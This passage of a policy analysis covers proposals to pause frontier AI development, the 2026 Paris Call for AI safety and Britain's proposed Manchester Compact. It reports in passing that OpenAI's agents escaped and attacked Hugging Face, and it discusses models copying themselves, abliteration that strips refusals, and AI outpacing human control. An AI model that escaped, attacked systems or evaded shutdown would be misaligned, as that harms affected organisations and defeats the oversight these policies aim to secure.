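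METR's work at Anthropic suggests what that third party could achieve. METR could publish its main conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions, but much of the evidence that readers could not see could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Under a conditional agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to accept METR's word about the other. They might do so if METR only had to announce whether a company had crossed a limit, since that would reveal far less than the evidence behind it.

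### Whether companies want protection from competitors

A limit on the most capable AI models would hurt the leading companies first, even though critics often suspect that large AI companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller ones out. Companies behind the leaders could keep improving until they reached the same limit, and the leaders would lose the advantage they had paid for.

In return, the leading companies could not be overtaken and could postpone their most expensive training runs. An agreement between competitors to hold back their best products also looks a lot like a cartel, which is one reason the companies need government help. If the three leading companies set the limit themselves, the suspicion that they were acting as a cartel would be much harder to dismiss. They could instead provide the data and let the limit be set by a regulator, or by something like Hassabis's standards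 body if most of its board were independent.

### Whether companies would keep their word

A trigger is most likely to go off when a company has just made a breakthrough and so has the most to lose by stopping.

OpenAI may already have faced this test. Its safety policy includes a "critical" level of risk, at which it has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached that level. By the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, though it did deactivate the unreleased model involved and restrict researchers' access to it. Anthropic, by contrast, declared its own threshold for accelerated research met in November. Companies do sometimes act on warning signs, but when they decide for themselves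 whether a threshold has been met, outsiders cannot tell whether they judged carefully or chose the convenient answer.

Governments would be under pressure too. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. If a pause cut those shares' value by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10%, which might well lead a president to decide that the evaluators had made a mistake. It would help if the pause began automatically and only a vote could end it, because anyone who wanted to override the evaluators would have to do so in public. A law would be stronger than a promise between companies, because a court could enforce it if a company changed its mind.

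### Whether democracies could do this alone

The economist Christian Catalini asked about the letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued at their current speed, the American lead of about three months would disappear in about three months. It might last six months if Chinese companies slowed to half their speed because they had no better American models to learn from. It might last longer if American companies have much stronger models that they have not released.

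A pause of a few months would be long enough to repair a monitoring system or run a thorough set of tests, but almost certainly too short to work out how to control superintelligence. Democracies could manage a brief pause among themselves, but a long one would need China's participation.

Democracies have one way to monitor Chinese progress without China's permission. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure how well it predicts text, as Ivanov did. American companies could agree to pause only while Chinese open models stayed above a certain perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. This condition would make the pause easier to accept and give Beijing advance notice of the terms. However, it would end the pause just as more companies were reaching the dangerous level, and it would miss any model that a Chinese company kept private.

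China would have more reason to join if its scientists helped choose the trigger, since it is unlikely to trust a number that OpenAI and Anthropic picked. The American and Chinese governments could start by comparing how they measure AI's share of AI research, without yet having to limit it. If they later agreed on a trigger, they could use the channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi approved in September to warn each other when someone reached it.

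## The Paris Call and the proposed Manchester Compact

In November 2026, France and Britain each tried to advance AI governance without waiting for the United States. President Emmanuel Macron won support from governments and companies for a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out what he wanted from a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which has no text yet. He hopes the G20 will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027.

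### Who signed in Paris

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people took part in Macron's meeting on November 9, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four research and campaign groups. The list published a day later in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

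Most of these governments are democracies, but the group does not require it. Bahrain's king, for example, appoints its government. France came to support this approach fairly late. In September it had not signed a call by leaders of more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither list includes Germany, Italy, South Korea or the EU as a body. Google's absence leaves out Google DeepMind, one of the three leading laboratories. Google and Meta had signed the White House's Joint Commitment in September, so they do not object to every voluntary promise. The Paris Call puts companies under the oversight of national authorities, whereas under the Joint Commitment auditors report only to a company's own board. That difference may have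 deterred the two companies, or they may not have wanted to sign before the US government.

### What the signatories promised

The strongest sentence in the Paris Call commits its signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized, with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on what standards exist. France, Finland and the Netherlands have the EU's AI Act, but Britain and the US federal government have no comparable law. The commitment adds little to the laws OpenAI already had to obey.

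Developers also promise to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". The second phrase weakens the promise more than the first, because a company that has never let outsiders test its models before release could call that its existing practice. The promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such qualification. But the signatories agree to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their tests, and the declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive. At Anthropic, redactions of this kind removed most of METR's most informative evidence.

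The promise on shutdown is the best part of the declaration. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, whereas the Council of Europe treaty mostly exempts research before release, and Hassabis's proposed reviews would start only when a company was ready to sell a model. But the commitment applies only to operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, and probably a model that has copied itself onto someone else's computers. Developers also promise only to have the mechanisms, and the declaration does not specify what would oblige them to use them.

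For open-weight models, developers "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration but do not promise to do anything about it. Abliteration is a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

The section on incident alerts is the most cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Under the Paris Call, OpenAI could be as slow to report another break-in as it was with the Australian health database without breaking any promise. By contrast, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

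Governments make one clear promise of their own, to give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels and protect them from retaliation. Employees at OpenAI who warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have used such a channel. Democracy matters most for this promise, because employees need independent courts and a free press if the government breaks it.

The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or secretariat, and it does not schedule another meeting. It names loss of control as a risk but does not mention AI that automates AI research, which many researchers expect to make control difficult. It gives no country a right to use another's models, although several signatories lost access to American ones in June. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include the word "verification" in a list of urgent needs, but the Canadian copy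 omits it.

### CeSIA's criticism and the red lines

Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, was a lead organizer of a much more demanding appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

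A red line is a ban on something too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The campaign's examples include letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

If a company's tests show that a new model can shut down a power grid, the company could publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its promises under the Paris Call, unless a national standard forbids the release. A red line on hacking agents would prohibit that release.

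With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have no enforceable agreement of this kind and will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. The deadline was ambitious but not unreasonable. It allowed fifteen months, longer than it took to negotiate the nuclear test ban after the Cuban missile crisis, though those negotiators could build on years of earlier talks and the crisis had just frightened them.

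In his post about the meeting, Macron said everyone's commitment would guarantee safety, which suggests how he would answer the demand for enforcement. That is too optimistic, because a commitment guarantees little when the company that made it can decide what is "appropriate". A better defense of the Paris Call is that red lines need the work it begins. The campaign has not settled on specific lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in talks. To enforce a ban on models that can disrupt a power grid, inspectors in different countries would have to agree on how to test for that ability. The Paris Call's shared methods and public repository of evaluation tools would help them agree.

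CeSIA is right about the text, but the declaration could still be useful if someone builds on it. The red lines campaign also drew broader support across the rivalry between the United States and China. Its supporters include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. No Chinese company or institution appears on either list of signatories in Paris.

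### The letter behind Burnham's warning

Burnham first proposed a G20 agreement on AI in September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly. He said Britain's ties to the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He planned to tell President Trump that Britain would take a measured approach, and he did not want to become a "doom-monger".

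He was more alarmed by November 30, when he told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", after which AI could improve itself in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. His main evidence was the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their main conclusion, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. De Zoete and Burnikell added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this, but they also found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

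The institute measures how long a hacking task AI can complete by itself. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. This is direct evidence of hacking ability but weaker evidence of whether AI can redesign itself, which is a different skill and harder for a government to measure from outside.

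The letter's most important point about timing is that clear proof of recursive self-improvement "may only become available once it is already under way". Amodei's rule for safety regulation, to act on each danger once there is good evidence of it, would then fail for the danger that matters most. But the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time, since a lack of proof would never count against it. It is a strong argument for measures that impose little burden and would produce earlier evidence, such as having companies report how much of their research AI is doing, but a weaker argument for burdensome ones, such as a long halt to training.

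Burnham also pointed to a cyberattack in late November that forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Britain's cybersecurity agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are good evidence that AI helps criminals, but people appear to have directed them, so they provide little evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

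### The four guardrails

Burnham wants international agreement on four principles, which he calls guardrails. The table sets each beside the nearest promise in the Paris Call.

| Burnham's guardrail | Nearest promise in the Paris Call | What a checkable rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Developers can shut down models within their control | A test of whether monitoring works, and a rule for when to shut a model down |
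| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Developers disclose known risks, and signatories see value in sharing alerts | A list of incidents to report and a deadline |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Developers support outside testing "where appropriate" | Access that a company cannot refuse |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Signatories focus on misuse in areas such as hacking and biological weapons | Limits on the abilities a company may release |

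According to the letter, the first guardrail is a goal that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The second and third are much easier to turn into rules. None of the four guardrails mentions recursive self-improvement, although Burnham gave it as the reason for urgency. A company could satisfy the second and third while automating all its research, as long as it told people about the automation and let experts examine it.

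### A compact with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia

After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 has a different membership, made up of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its members include China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, India and Turkey, all of which V-Dem classes as autocracies. A democracy would lead the work on the compact, but autocracies would also help decide what it says.

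The G20's broad membership is mostly an advantage for control of AI, because it includes the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. An autocrat can also sincerely support Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", because it does not specify which humans. Xi Jinping called for human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen. Burnham also said on November 30 that elected governments must shape AI's future. Saudi Arabia has no elected national government, so a G20 text is unlikely to include that idea. It is also unlikely to include any promise to keep AI out of censorship or surveillance. Democracies that want those protections will have to agree on them elsewhere.

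The G20 has no charter or permanent staff, and because it works by consensus, any member can block a text, perhaps over an unrelated dispute. The United States may be as hard to persuade as China, since Trump has rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But his administration signed the non-binding Delhi Declaration in February, so a compact of voluntary principles is possible.

There is a precedent from Trump's first term. In May 2019 the OECD, most of whose members are democracies, adopted a set of AI principles, and the following month the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States all agreed to safeguards that included a capacity for human decision-making, where appropriate. This shows how quickly a standard written mainly by democracies can spread when it is not binding. A Manchester Compact as general as these principles would probably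 have as little effect on a frontier laboratory.

If consensus fails, Burnham could open the compact to any government willing to sign. Brazil did something similar during its 2024 G20 presidency with an alliance against hunger, which more than 80 countries joined at launch. For AI, however, a large number of signatories would be a poor substitute for two particular governments.

### What could happen before November 2027

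Burnham will host the G20 leaders in Manchester in November 2027. He has admitted that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will more than quadruple by then, compared with growing about two and a half times at the old rate. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, quite possibly before the leaders meet. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's first four months in office suggest that his timeline could shift dramatically.

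The first chance for discussion is the G20 meeting in Miami, which had not taken place by December 5. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the meeting. Because the United States is the host, the standards may get little time on the agenda, but other governments and companies can start using them without a G20 decision.

Incident reporting could move fastest. The nine governments on the Dutch list could agree on which incidents to report and set a 24-hour deadline, applying it first to the companies that have already signed. A convention on reporting nuclear accidents came into force six months after Chernobyl, and a voluntary arrangement needs no ratification. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would be very useful to a signatory such as Sierra Leone that cannot test frontier models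 itself.

Britain could get earlier warning of self-improvement by asking companies to tell the institute every month how much of their research is led by AI. Anthropic has already published an estimate, and Burnham discussed the pace of progress with Amodei and Hassabis two days before his statement. The Paris Call's promise to disclose known risks gives Burnham a reasonable basis for asking Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google has made no such promise in the Call.

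Burnham's statement called for international agreement but did not announce a British AI law. The only bill the Prime Minister's Office mentions is the one on cybersecurity. There is a case for agreeing on international principles first, because Britain is a modest market and a company facing an unusual British rule might release its models there late or not at all. Rules shared by several countries are harder for companies to avoid, and complying with them costs less than complying with different rules in each country.

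The strongest sentence in the Paris Call, which Britain signed, relies on standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Until Britain has such standards, its signature adds little. It could recognize parts of the EU's code of practice rather than invent its own standards, and give its own institute a legal right to test models. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a law granting that right could apply to one of the three leading laboratories without the consent of the United States, China or the rest of the G20. It would also make British testing less dependent on the goodwill of American companies and the White House.
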